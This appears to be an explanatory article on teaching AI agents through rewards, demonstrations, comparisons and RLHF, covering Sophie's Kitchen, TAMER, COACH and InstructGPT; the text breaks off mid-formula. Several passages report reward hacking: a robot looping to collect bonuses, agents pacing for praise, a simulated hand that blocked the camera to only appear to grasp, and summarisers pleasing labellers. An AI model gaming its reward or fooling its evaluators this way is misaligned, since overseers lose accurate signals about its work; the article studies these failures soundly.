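# How people teach artificial agents, and learn with them, during training and deployment

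## What it means to teach an artificial agent, and when it can happen

An artificial agent is a computer program, sometimes with a robot body, that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses what to do next. People can shape those choices without rewriting the program. They can do the task themselves while the agent records it, reward or punish what it does, pick the better of two attempts, take over the controls, or explain what they want in words. Research on this goes by several names, including imitation learning, interactive reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. It covers robots, code editors and chat assistants.

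Three questions recur from a simulated kitchen robot of 2005 to the chat assistants of 2026. What does the person's signal mean? When, if ever, should the teaching stop? Does the agent change, or the person, or both?

### Learning from reward

Suppose a kitchen robot's only job is to move a mug from the table to a shelf. The state is whatever matters for the next decision, which here means where the robot and the mug are and whether the robot is holding the mug. An action is one thing the robot can do, such as pick up, carry or put down. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. In large systems it is usually a neural network, but for one mug a small lookup table would be enough. The reward is a number the robot receives after each action, say 10 when the mug reaches the shelf and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and error to increase the total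 reward.

Later rewards count for less. The designer chooses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. Seen from the start, a run is worth

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that shelves the mug on its third action gets a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Two wasted steps lower that to about 6.6, so the direct route has the higher return even though no one rewarded speed separately.

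The reward comes at the end, and the robot still has to work out which earlier actions led to it. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow. After each action it makes this correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

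Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and η sets the size of the correction. If every estimate starts at 0 and η = 0.5, the first successful run changes only the estimate for "put down at the shelf", from 0 to 5. On the second run "carry" rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, and on the third "pick up" rises to about 1. The reward's effect reaches back only one more step with each run, which is slow even for a three-step task.

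The robot also has to find the shelf by chance first. A common method is to take the best-rated action most of the time and a random one now and then, but random actions in a kitchen can break mugs. So the owner may want to help by rewarding progress. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 2 whenever it picks up the mug. Picking it up and shelving it now earns 2 + 8.1 = 10.1. Picking it up, putting it back on the table and picking it up again, forever, earns 2 + 1.62 + 1.31 + …, which adds up to 10.5, so the best policy is never to shelve the mug. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way that the people who set it did not want. With a bonus of 1 the robot would still shelve the mug, so the failure depends on the size of a bonus that the owner probably chose by feel.

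A designer can fix this by giving every state a score Φ and adding a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from state s to state s′. If the mug on the table scores 0, putting it back loses exactly the bonus gained by picking it up, after discounting, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the two moves. *Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that bonuses of this form don't change the ranking of policies. Few people who press a reward button are likely to calculate this mentally.

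### The channels of teaching

Reward is one of several ways to get a person's knowledge into an agent. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies human feedback along nine dimensions, such as whether it evaluates or instructs and whether it concerns behaviour the person has actually seen. Most teaching happens through five channels.

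A demonstration is a record of a person doing the task. The owner steers the robot's arm from table to shelf, and the robot stores each state with the action the owner took in it. The owner must have the time to do this and be able to do the task, through the robot's body if necessary. The demonstration gives the agent an action for every state along the way. The agent can copy those actions or use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward that would explain them. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) states the usual assumption that the demonstration is optimal by the person's own internal standard. This assumption is often too optimistic. A demonstration also contains nothing about states the person never entered, so a robot that copies it and drifts off course can make errors that compound.

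Evaluative feedback is a judgement of what the agent did, such as a reward, a punishment or a thumbs-up. The owner needs no skill with the arm, only the ability to tell a good result from a bad one. But the agent gets much less information, because a score doesn't show what would have been better. Somebody also has to decide which action the score belongs to, since a "no" that comes two seconds late may be matched to the wrong one. Metz and colleagues point out that when people choose when to comment, a missing comment may mean agreement, and the comments they do make tend to mark very good or very bad behaviour.

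In a preference comparison, a person watches two attempts, or reads two answers, and picks the better one. Someone who cannot say whether a kitchen deserves a 6 or a 7 for tidiness may still know which of two kitchens is tidier. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) counts comparisons as a form of evaluative feedback, and so do Metz and colleagues. Comparisons need a separate name because they show which attempt is better but not how good either one is, and both may be bad. Developers often use many of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how a person would score a behaviour.

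An intervention happens while the agent is working. The owner sees the mug tilting, takes hold of the arm, straightens it and lets go. The person has to keep watching, react in time and be able to do at least that part of the task. The intervention gives the agent a correction at the point where its policy went wrong, and also signals that someone found the situation bad enough to step in. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* writes a correction as a change Δξ to the agent's trajectory ξ, its sequence of states and actions, where ξ + Δξ is better than ξ, though not necessarily good.

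Instruction is teaching in words, through commands ("put it on the shelf"), rules ("wet mugs go on the rack"), explanations or corrections. Metz and colleagues use "instructive" more broadly, to include demonstrations and physical corrections. One sentence can cover situations that nobody has met yet, but the person has to put what they want into words, and the agent has to connect those words to objects and actions. Thomaz, Lieven and colleagues, in *Interaction for Task Instruction and Learning*, describe this as a matter of common ground. Teacher and learner need the same understanding of what is on the table, how far the task has got and what "the rack" refers to, and a mismatch is a cue for more teaching. They also suggest choosing the teaching method to suit the level of the task, such as guiding the robot's arm by hand for a single movement and using language for a long job in which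 only some steps must happen in a particular order.

Some signals come from people who are not trying to teach. If the owner moves the mug to another shelf after the robot has left, the move is implicit feedback, a signal inferred from what users do rather than from ratings they give. It takes no extra effort from the owner, but it is hard to interpret, because the robot may have chosen the wrong shelf or the owner may have moved the mug while making tea.

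*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a way to read many of these signals with one formula. Treat the signal as a choice c that the person made from a set of options C, and suppose that people choose better options more often, though not always:

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), with the sum over all c′ in C

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that the choice stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the owner compares the direct trip, worth 8.1, with the detour, worth 6.6. With β = 1 the owner picks the direct trip about 82% of the time, and with β = 0 the owner picks it half the time. The agent observes the owner's choices and looks for the reward that makes them likely.

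For a comparison, the set C contains two options. For a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have produced, so one demonstration can carry much more information than one comparison. For language, it contains everything the person could have said, and each statement stands for all the trajectories that would satisfy it. The designer has to guess both the set and the person's reasons for choosing, and these guesses can be wrong. For example, an owner might press "good" to encourage a robot before it has done anything. If C leaves out the options the owner was choosing among, the agent will infer the wrong reward, even though the owner's signal was sincere.

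Training data also differs in whose behaviour it records. Data is on-policy when the current version of the agent produced it, and off-policy when it came from any other source, such as an earlier version, another program or a human demonstrator. An intervention produces both kinds, because the data includes the agent's actions that led to the trouble and the person's actions to correct it. On-policy data shows the agent's present mistakes, but it becomes out of date as soon as the policy changes. Q-learning can learn from off-policy data, so it can still use old records and demonstrations. For large language models, *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that off-policy updates tend to pull a model far from its earlier behaviour and make it forget more, while on-policy methods are better at limiting forgetting.

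### Before release and after it

A large language model learns in phases. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines pre-training as learning to predict text from a massive and varied collection, and post-training as later training on a target dataset that is often orders of magnitude smaller and usually narrower. The paper focuses on an intermediate phase that uses more specialised material, such as code and mathematics. Little of pre-training is teaching in the ordinary sense, because most of the people who wrote the text were addressing other people. Deliberate teaching mostly begins in post-training. According to Hou and colleagues, this typically starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, followed by one or more rounds of learning from preferences or rewards.

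Not all writers use these terms this way. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article, describes current models as "pretrained on all the data, before being released into the world", using one word for every phase. Metz and colleagues call a household robot pre-trained when it has practised in simulation. From here on, pre-training means only the first phase, on large general data, and "training before release" means all training before users get the agent. A small agent that learns one task from scratch therefore has no pre-training.

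Most language models do not learn after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means that the weights, the numbers inside the model, no longer change, so people use the same model that evaluators tested. Developers may still collect feedback from users, such as a thumbs-down, but they use it, if at all, to train a new version, which they evaluate before release.

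A model whose weights are frozen can still change its behavior in response to lessons given as text. An instruction typed into a conversation works while it remains in the model's context. Software around the model can also store the lesson and return it to the context weeks later. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) built a memory that does this without changing the model's weights. When a task ends, the agent receives a verdict and, in one version of the set-up, the correct solution if it failed. It then writes down one rule of the form "when this happens, do that", and it can search its stored rules during later tasks.

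The alternative is to update the weights while the agent is in use. The Oxford article illustrates this with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. By the sixth month, it is no longer the model that evaluators tested. Updating the weights is attractive because a CodeBot with frozen weights cannot learn a team's conventions and will repeat a mistake that its users have corrected a hundred times. Stored text partly solves this problem, but only if the agent retrieves the right note when it needs it.

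Updating a model's weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses that a model's refusals of harmful requests are stored in the same weights as its skills, so an update could erase the refusals too. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that develops the memory they tested, also cite the expense of training equipment and the need for a new safety review for every update.

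The two routes differ most when a lesson turns out to be bad. Anyone with access can delete a note, but no reliable method exists for removing one lesson from a model's weights. Stored text can still do harm, because it too changes what the agent does after evaluation ends. Tablan and colleagues commit new rules to memory only after a task has ended, to keep out confident mistakes. A robot may need both routes. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) proposes that the system sort new situations into those it has already mastered, those it can handle with new context and those that require new weights. Any weight update should then balance three things: learning the new task, keeping old abilities and limiting unwanted changes.

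### Who adapts to whom

Over a month in the same kitchen, the robot and its owner can each adapt to the other. The robot may start placing mugs with their handles facing out because the owner likes them that way. The owner may notice that the robot drops wet mugs and start drying them first, which can happen even if the robot learns nothing. The owner has changed their mental model, a picture of what the robot can do and how it will react. Co-learning is a design in which the person and the agent both learn about the task and each other by working together.

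Usage in the literature is loose. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, note that researchers sometimes treat "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" as synonyms. Even in a review built around mutual learning, about 6% of the papers described adaptation on one side only. (The figure is no guide to the field at large, since the reviewers went looking for two-way studies.)

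*Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) distinguishes co-adaptation, co-learning and co-evolution by time, persistence and purpose. Co-adaptation takes seconds to hours, and its effects may not last. Co-learning takes hours to weeks, has learning as an explicit goal and produces behaviour that persists, possibly in other settings too. Co-evolution refers to changes that build up over weeks to years. The paper also divides co-learning into two alternating stages, in which the partners first adapt to each other, often without noticing, and then communicate about what has changed so that they can keep it and use it elsewhere. On this account, the owner and the robot have not finished co-learning until they have communicated in some form about drying the mugs.

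An earlier definition, in *Human-AI Co-Learning for Data-Driven AI* (2019), requires mutual understanding, mutual benefit and mutual growth. It is better to measure benefit separately than to include it in the definition, because two partners can learn a lot about each other and still get worse at the task.

If a robot breaks fewer mugs in its fourth week than in its first, it may have improved, or its owner may have learned to keep it away from the good ones. Van Zoelen and colleagues argue that researchers have to study both partners, through the interactions between them, because the team's final score cannot show which of the two has learned.

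## Teaching by reward and punishment: Sophie's Kitchen

Sophie's Kitchen is a computer game in which a person teaches a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake, using the mouse to reward and punish it. Most earlier trainable agents treated a person's reward like any other reward from the environment, which works only if people give rewards in the way the learning algorithm requires. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal used the game to test whether people do.

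### Eighteen people and a reward slider

Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray start on the shelf. To bake the cake, Sophie has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down or use it on another object. Even this small kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, count as disasters, which give Sophie a reward of −1 and restart the attempt.

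Sophie learns by Q-learning, the same method as the mug robot, with a correction size of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75. While Sophie works, the teacher can drag the mouse up to send a reward of up to +1, or down to send a punishment of up to −1. The teacher can also click on an object to show that a message is about it. The algorithm didn't use the choice of object, but the researchers recorded it to find out what people were trying to communicate.

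The 18 participants rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, with a wide spread. They trained Sophie for as long as they liked and received $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could then bake alone. All but one succeeded. (A software error interrupted four sessions, so some of the analysis covers only 13 people.)

The instructions described the messages as feedback, and participants knew that they could not tell Sophie what to do, but many tried anyway. Someone who uses object rewards as feedback should click on the object that Sophie has just used, but eight people did this with fewer than half of their object rewards. Rewards given to the empty bowl and the empty tray are clearer evidence. Sophie has achieved nothing with an empty tray that is still on the shelf, so a person who rewards it is probably asking her to pick it up. Fifteen of the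 18 participants gave rewards of this kind.

Q-learning cannot interpret such a hint. Suppose Sophie has just put down the spoon, and the teacher rewards the tray, meaning "get this next". The algorithm credits the reward to putting down the spoon. If the estimated value of that action was 0, a reward of +1 raises it to at least 0.3, and Sophie becomes more likely to put the spoon down again.

People also gave more rewards than punishments, with 69.8% of their messages positive on average. Sophie's improvement cannot explain this, because most participants already favoured rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have wanted to encourage Sophie, and several said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have given up on punishment because Sophie showed no immediate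 reaction to it. This first study could not separate the two explanations. The researchers proposed an "undo" response, in which a robot punished for picking something up puts it down again.

The third finding is that people changed how they gave feedback as their mental models of Sophie changed. The researchers expected feedback to decline during the session, but the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training and averaged 0.77 over the whole session. Participants said they came to realise that their feedback was helping, even when Sophie did not respond at once. Many described Sophie as learning in stages, which is a fair description of a Q-learning agent, since it explores more or less at random and often shows what it has learned only after a restart. Many also stopped using object clicks after correctly noticing that they had no special effect. Giving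 more rewards later in training didn't suit the algorithm, though, because Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones. The evidence linking the changes in feedback to the changes in mental models comes mostly from interviews, since no comparison group taught a different kind of learner.

Thomaz and Breazeal followed this up in 2006 by giving teachers a separate guidance channel. A teacher could point Sophie towards an object before its next action and keep the slider for judging what it had done. Compared with people who had only the slider, those with both channels taught the task in about half as many attempts and fewer than half as many actions, with over a third fewer failures. A separate channel stops hints from being mistaken for praise, but sincere praise can also mislead an agent that maximises reward.

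### Why an agent should not simply maximise praise

Suppose a goal is three steps away, and a person gives +1 for each step towards it and 0 for each step back. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the goal earns

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

and the attempt ends. An agent that steps forward and back forever earns

1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.656 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

An agent that maximises total reward will therefore never reach the goal. When it is one step away, finishing earns 1, but stepping back, stepping forward again and then finishing earns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The same is true every time it is one step away, so it always earns more by turning back again.

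The teacher could prevent this by giving a reward of about 4.8 for the final step, or by taking away at least 0.72 for each step back. A designer could instead lower the discount factor below about 0.62, which makes finishing the better choice because γ + γ² is then less than 1. A badly chosen bonus caused the same kind of loop in the mug example, but here the person has simply praised every correct step.

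People do teach like this. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked 39 people to help train 24 virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering a garden. Each dog made one move, and the participant responded on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding and praise to treats. The researchers also asked them which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would prefer to nothing. Based on these answers, 36 of the 39 had given feedback that a dog could exploit by walking in a loop. One group of 16 tended to reward any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could have collected praise by pacing up and down.

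An earlier paper, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), tested whether people would notice the loop if they taught a single dog for longer. Thirty-seven people each trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog followed preset moves, improving for five days, behaving perfectly for two and walking the loop on the last. On that day, 24 of the 37 people still gave the loop more reward than punishment. This was a smaller share than in the test with separate dogs, and some people had begun to cut their rewards. People had kept track of the dog's ability, since their ratings of it closely followed its programmed skill, with an average correlation of 0.93.

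To test what happens when the learner can exploit the rewards, Ho and colleagues ran a further experiment in which 180 people taught dogs that learned from them instead of following a fixed script. Four types of dog maximised reward. Two others treated a reward as evidence that the last action was the one the teacher wanted. People taught all six types to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated rewards as evidence reliably learned to enter the house. A simulated teacher was able to teach all the reward-maximising dogs by giving a large reward at the house and punishing steps backward. The human teachers didn't switch to this strategy, nor did they lower their rewards for intermediate steps when a dog was exploiting them. They even gave slightly larger rewards to dogs that planned ahead, which were better at exploiting the rewards.

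Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward mainly to communicate that an action was right. An agent that treats each reward as something to accumulate misinterprets their feedback.

Knox and Stone (2014) reached a similar result with a different method in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They modelled the rewards that each of 19 people had given in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley, and then had agents maximise the rewards that these models predicted. All 19 agents performed as badly as the task allowed with no discounting, and 18 did with a discount factor of 0.99. However, the 19 people had taught an agent that considered only immediate reward, and they might have taught one that also considered future reward differently.

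A second experiment addressed that objection by having people train agents in real time in a small maze, with discount factors from 0 to 1. Success fell as the discount factor rose, and 86.6% of the trainers created at least one loop with a positive total reward. Some trainers adapted. At discount factors of 0.99 and above, most trainers gave more punishment than reward, and the agents that reached the goal had received relatively more punishment than those that never did. Constant punishment can work because an agent that is punished at every step does best by ending the attempt quickly. It stops working if failure also ends the attempt and is closer than the goal, as happened when Knox and Stone added a pit to the maze.

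### TAMER: predicting what the person will reward

One remedy is to stop adding up future rewards. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduces a framework called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A TAMER agent predicts how the person will respond to each available action and chooses the one it expects to get the most positive response.

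*Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, a companion paper (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009), argues for this approach. In a game of checkers, the rules may give no reward until the end, but a person watching can criticise a move as soon as it happens, because they can see where it leads. If the feedback already takes a move's future consequences into account, the agent doesn't need to calculate them itself.

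Let h be the person's feedback and Ĥ(s, a) the agent's prediction of it for action a in state s. In the versions that Knox and Stone tested, the prediction is a weighted sum of features, Ĥ(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), where φ describes the situation and the action in numbers and w contains the weights to be learned. After each piece of feedback the agent makes this correction:

w ← w + η [h − w · φ(s, a)] φ(s, a)

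It then acts by choosing

a = argmax Ĥ(s, a)

The bracket contains the error in the prediction. Q-learning has a similar bracket, but with an extra term for the value of the next state. In the three-step example, with a separate weight for each action in each state and η = 0.2, the first +1 for a forward step raises its prediction from 0 to 0.2. The second raises it to 0.36, and further rewards bring it closer to 1. The prediction for stepping back stays at 0, so the agent steps forward every time and reaches the goal.

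When the person gives no feedback, the agent changes nothing, since the person may have looked away, or may be satisfied and have stopped teaching. In many tasks the agent also doesn't need to explore at random. If its top-ranked action is bad, repeated punishment lowers the feedback it predicts for that action until another ranks higher, and the agent tries that one instead.

Delayed feedback is a problem in fast tasks. In Mountain Car the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for a person to judge each action separately. TAMER assumes that the feedback refers to some moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. An action that fills 0.15 seconds of the 0.4-second window receives 0.15 / 0.4, or 37.5%, of the credit. The agent replaces φ in the update with the average of the recent actions' features, weighted by their credit.

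Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and 19 trained them on Mountain Car. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task could not program. By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Several methods that learned without a person had made no progress after 100 games, although the best of them cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. On Mountain Car, TAMER agents did better than a well-tuned conventional learner for about the first five attempts and comparably after that. Agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the conventional learner. Human feedback helped the agents learn quickly at first, but it also made their final performance depend on what the teachers could judge and communicate.

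Another drawback of the short view is that the agent learns which actions the person approves of, but not the purpose behind them. If someone blocks the usual route, the agent has no goal from which to plan a new one, so the person has to teach the detour step by step. In their 2014 article, Knox and Stone tried to let the agent look ahead again without bringing back the loop. They kept TAMER's model of human reward and added a planner that maximised the predicted rewards over time. They also had the agent return to the start after reaching the goal and continue to collect rewards.

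In the three-step example, this change makes the direct route the best one. The agent now earns +1 on every step, for a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, more than any route with backward steps. In the maze, almost all trainers succeeded with a discount factor of 0.99, and the trained agents coped better with changes to their surroundings. But the maze had only 30 cells, so the planner could update its plan for all of them about 40 times between steps. When the researchers used a planner that mostly updated the area around the agent, as larger problems require, performance fell again. They recommended that current applications consider only immediate reward and that the use of future reward be left to research.

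### COACH: feedback that depends on what the learner usually does

TAMER works best if a teacher always gives the same feedback for the same action in the same situation. Its designers suspected that people don't always teach this way, since a teacher may expect more of an agent as it improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this idea with another virtual dog.

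Participants had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, some people saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green, some saw an alright dog that took a detour around it, and some saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Feedback on the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to 50, averaged +9.8 among people who had watched the bad dog, −18.3 among those who had watched the alright dog, and −10.8 among those who had watched the good dog. The step was identical for every group, so the feedback must have depended on what people had seen the dog do before.

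MacGlashan and colleagues propose the advantage function as a model of such feedback:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a and then continuing as usual, and V(s) is the average value of what the agent currently does in that state. The advantage is how much better an action is than what the agent usually does. Suppose the route through the green is worth 2, the detour 5 and the shortest permitted route 8. The detour then has an advantage of 5 − 2 = +3 for a dog that nearly always crosses the green, but 5 − 8 = −3 for one that nearly always takes the shortest permitted route. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a teacher can therefore praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punish it later. The advantage of the best route also shrinks towards 0 as the dog adopts it, which fits the common observation that people praise less as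 a learner improves.

The dog experiment supports this model only in part. Under the model, a dog that repeats its usual route should get feedback near 0, and one that has become worse should get the most punishment. But people punished the alright dog for repeating its usual route, and their responses to the alright and good dogs did not differ significantly. They may have been comparing the dog with the ideal route as well as with its own past behavior.

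The algorithm built on this idea is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an actor-critic method, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions, while another (the critic) estimates whether each one turned out better or worse than usual. COACH puts the person in the place of the critic. If θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy and π(s, a) for the probability of taking action a in state s, then feedback f changes the policy by

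Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and α sets the size of the change. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions getting more chances to receive feedback. With two equally likely actions and α = 0.05, feedback of +1 raises the chosen action's probability from 50% to about 51%, and +4 raises it to about 55%. Feedback of 0 changes nothing, so a satisfied teacher can stop giving feedback.

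If the feedback equals the advantage on average, this rule leads to a policy that no small change can improve. To meet that condition exactly, a teacher would have to know the agent's policy, but in practice people estimate it by watching the agent act.

The researchers tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a game controller to send feedback of +1, +4 or −1. COACH matched each signal to the robot's action about 0.2 seconds earlier. It also kept an eligibility trace, a fading record of past actions, so that those actions received some of the feedback too. For +1 and −1, the record faded by 5% per step, so an action from one second earlier kept about a fifth of its weight. For +4, it hardly faded, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence of actions at once.

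The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. Three were simple reactions to a pink ball, such as following it or backing away when it came close. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away, then to do the same with a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot moved back and forth between them. For the fifth, the trainer used the ball as a lure, as animal trainers do. After the robot had learned to follow the ball, the trainer led it to the cylinder and gave it a reward of +4 when it arrived, which reinforced the whole trip. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball.

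TAMER learned the three simple behaviours on the same robot but neither of the others, and it tended to forget old lessons while learning new ones. Its update rule explains why, since a positive reward can lower the prediction for the action it rewards. Suppose TAMER predicts 3 for staying still and 2.8 for moving forward, because the trainer earlier sent many rewards in quick succession. The robot stays, and the trainer approves with a single +1. With η = 0.2, the prediction for staying falls to 3 + 0.2 × (1 − 3) = 2.6, so the robot moves forward. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of failure on the real robot, which left after being rewarded for staying. In COACH, even small positive feedback makes the action more likely.

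These robot tests are more a demonstration than a fair comparison, because the only trainer was one of the paper's authors and taught in a style that suits COACH. The team also compared the algorithms in a simulated grid with three styles of artificial feedback. TAMER did slightly better than COACH when the feedback marked correct actions. COACH did best when the feedback followed the advantage function, and in that condition 29% of the TAMER runs never improved in 100 attempts. But the simulated TAMER added up feedback instead of correcting a prediction, so this result is weaker evidence against the original TAMER.

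Later researchers kept TAMER's central idea, a learned model of a person's judgement, but replaced its hand-picked features with deep neural networks that can handle much larger inputs. Reward models trained on preference comparisons use the same idea. Other work followed the Sophie study's suggestion that a learner should show its teacher more of its internal state. Knox and Stone reported that displaying an agent's confidence or past performance changed how much feedback people gave and how well the agent learned. Neither TAMER nor COACH can use the hints that 15 of Sophie's 18 teachers tried to give, because both apply feedback to actions the agent has already taken. A reward meant as "get the tray next" would still reinforce putting down the spoon.

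## Teaching by comparing behaviours: from a simulated backflip to chat assistants

TAMER needs a person to watch the agent act, which is practical for a few games of Tetris but not for an agent that needs thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people instead compared pairs of short video clips, and a reward model scored everything else the agent did. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

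### Nine hundred choices

Three processes run side by side. The agent acts in a simulation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes its policy to increase the reward that the reward model predicts. The program shows a person pairs of clips of this behaviour, each clip one or two seconds long, and the person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward model trains on all the choices so far, and the agent keeps learning from the updated predictions, without ever receiving the game's real score.

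Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers the first clip:

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

This is the choice formula from the mug example, with two options and β = 1. Suppose the goal is a backflip, and the reward model gives a total of 2 to a clip of a half-turn and 1 to a clip of a fall. It then predicts that a person will pick the half-turn 73% of the time. Adding 100 to both totals would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them. Chess ratings similarly predict results from the difference between two players' ratings.

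Training reduces −log P for the choice the person made. If the person picks the half-turn, this loss is 0.31, and the correction to the difference between the totals is proportional to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the person picks the fall, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is proportional to 0.73, in the other direction. The surprising choice therefore produces a correction nearly three times as large as the expected one. People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one choice in ten is random, which keeps the predicted probability from exceeding 95%, however different the clips are.

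In one test, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned from 900 choices to do a backflip, land upright and repeat the flip. Making the choices took less than an hour of a person's time. Meanwhile, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent gained about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, but the result was less elegant. They made the 900 choices themselves, but for most of the standard tasks they hired contractors, who were given only a one- or two-sentence description. With 700 choices per task, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 choices.

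A person can only judge what a clip shows. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI fixed this by adding lines to the picture that helped people judge depth.

Comparisons can help with the loops that praise caused in the earlier experiments. If a person sees a clip of an agent pacing back and forth and another of it reaching the goal, choosing the second shows that the pacing is worth less in total, even if half its steps go the right way. But this works only if the agent has already started pacing when someone is there to compare clips.

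### Collecting all the labels at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training, after which the reward model stayed fixed while the agent went on learning. They used as many labels as in the normal version, 700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. A program supplied the labels by always preferring the clip with the higher true score, so human error could not explain any difference.

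The agents trained this way performed poorly. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. They played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

The researchers' explanation is that an agent visits different states as it improves, so a reward model trained only on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, a beginner misses most balls. Early clips can teach the reward model that missing is bad, but they probably contain few winning shots. An agent that returns every ball then earns as much reward as this model can give. Later labels would favour a clip in which the agent happened to win a point over a clip of the endless rally, and the reward model would learn that winning points is good.

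Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to be interleaved with learning. In their normal version, they asked for more labels early on and gradually slowed down, so that after twice as many steps they were asking about half as often. All of this happened during training, so the finding doesn't imply that feedback must continue after release. It applies most strongly to agents that start from nothing, because their behaviour changes so much. A language model that can already write a reasonable answer may not move as far from the behaviour that people have labelled.

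### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Researchers soon applied the method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models. A prompt replaces the situation, and two written answers replace the clips. Early experiments showed how closely a model could follow its labellers' tastes. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a model trained on 60,000 labels learned to summarise articles by copying whole sentences, because the labellers, whom the researchers had asked only to check for accuracy, preferred copied sentences. In OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, the labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models wrote the longest ones allowed. Even so, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, or weights, trained with human feedback outperformed one with 12 billion that had learned only from examples.

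InstructGPT extended this to general requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began with GPT-3, a model that predicts internet text, and hired about 40 contractors. In the first step, the contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts. In the second, they ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, and a reward model learned from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. In the third, the language model practised on 31,000 prompts without human labels and learned to increase this reward:

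r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

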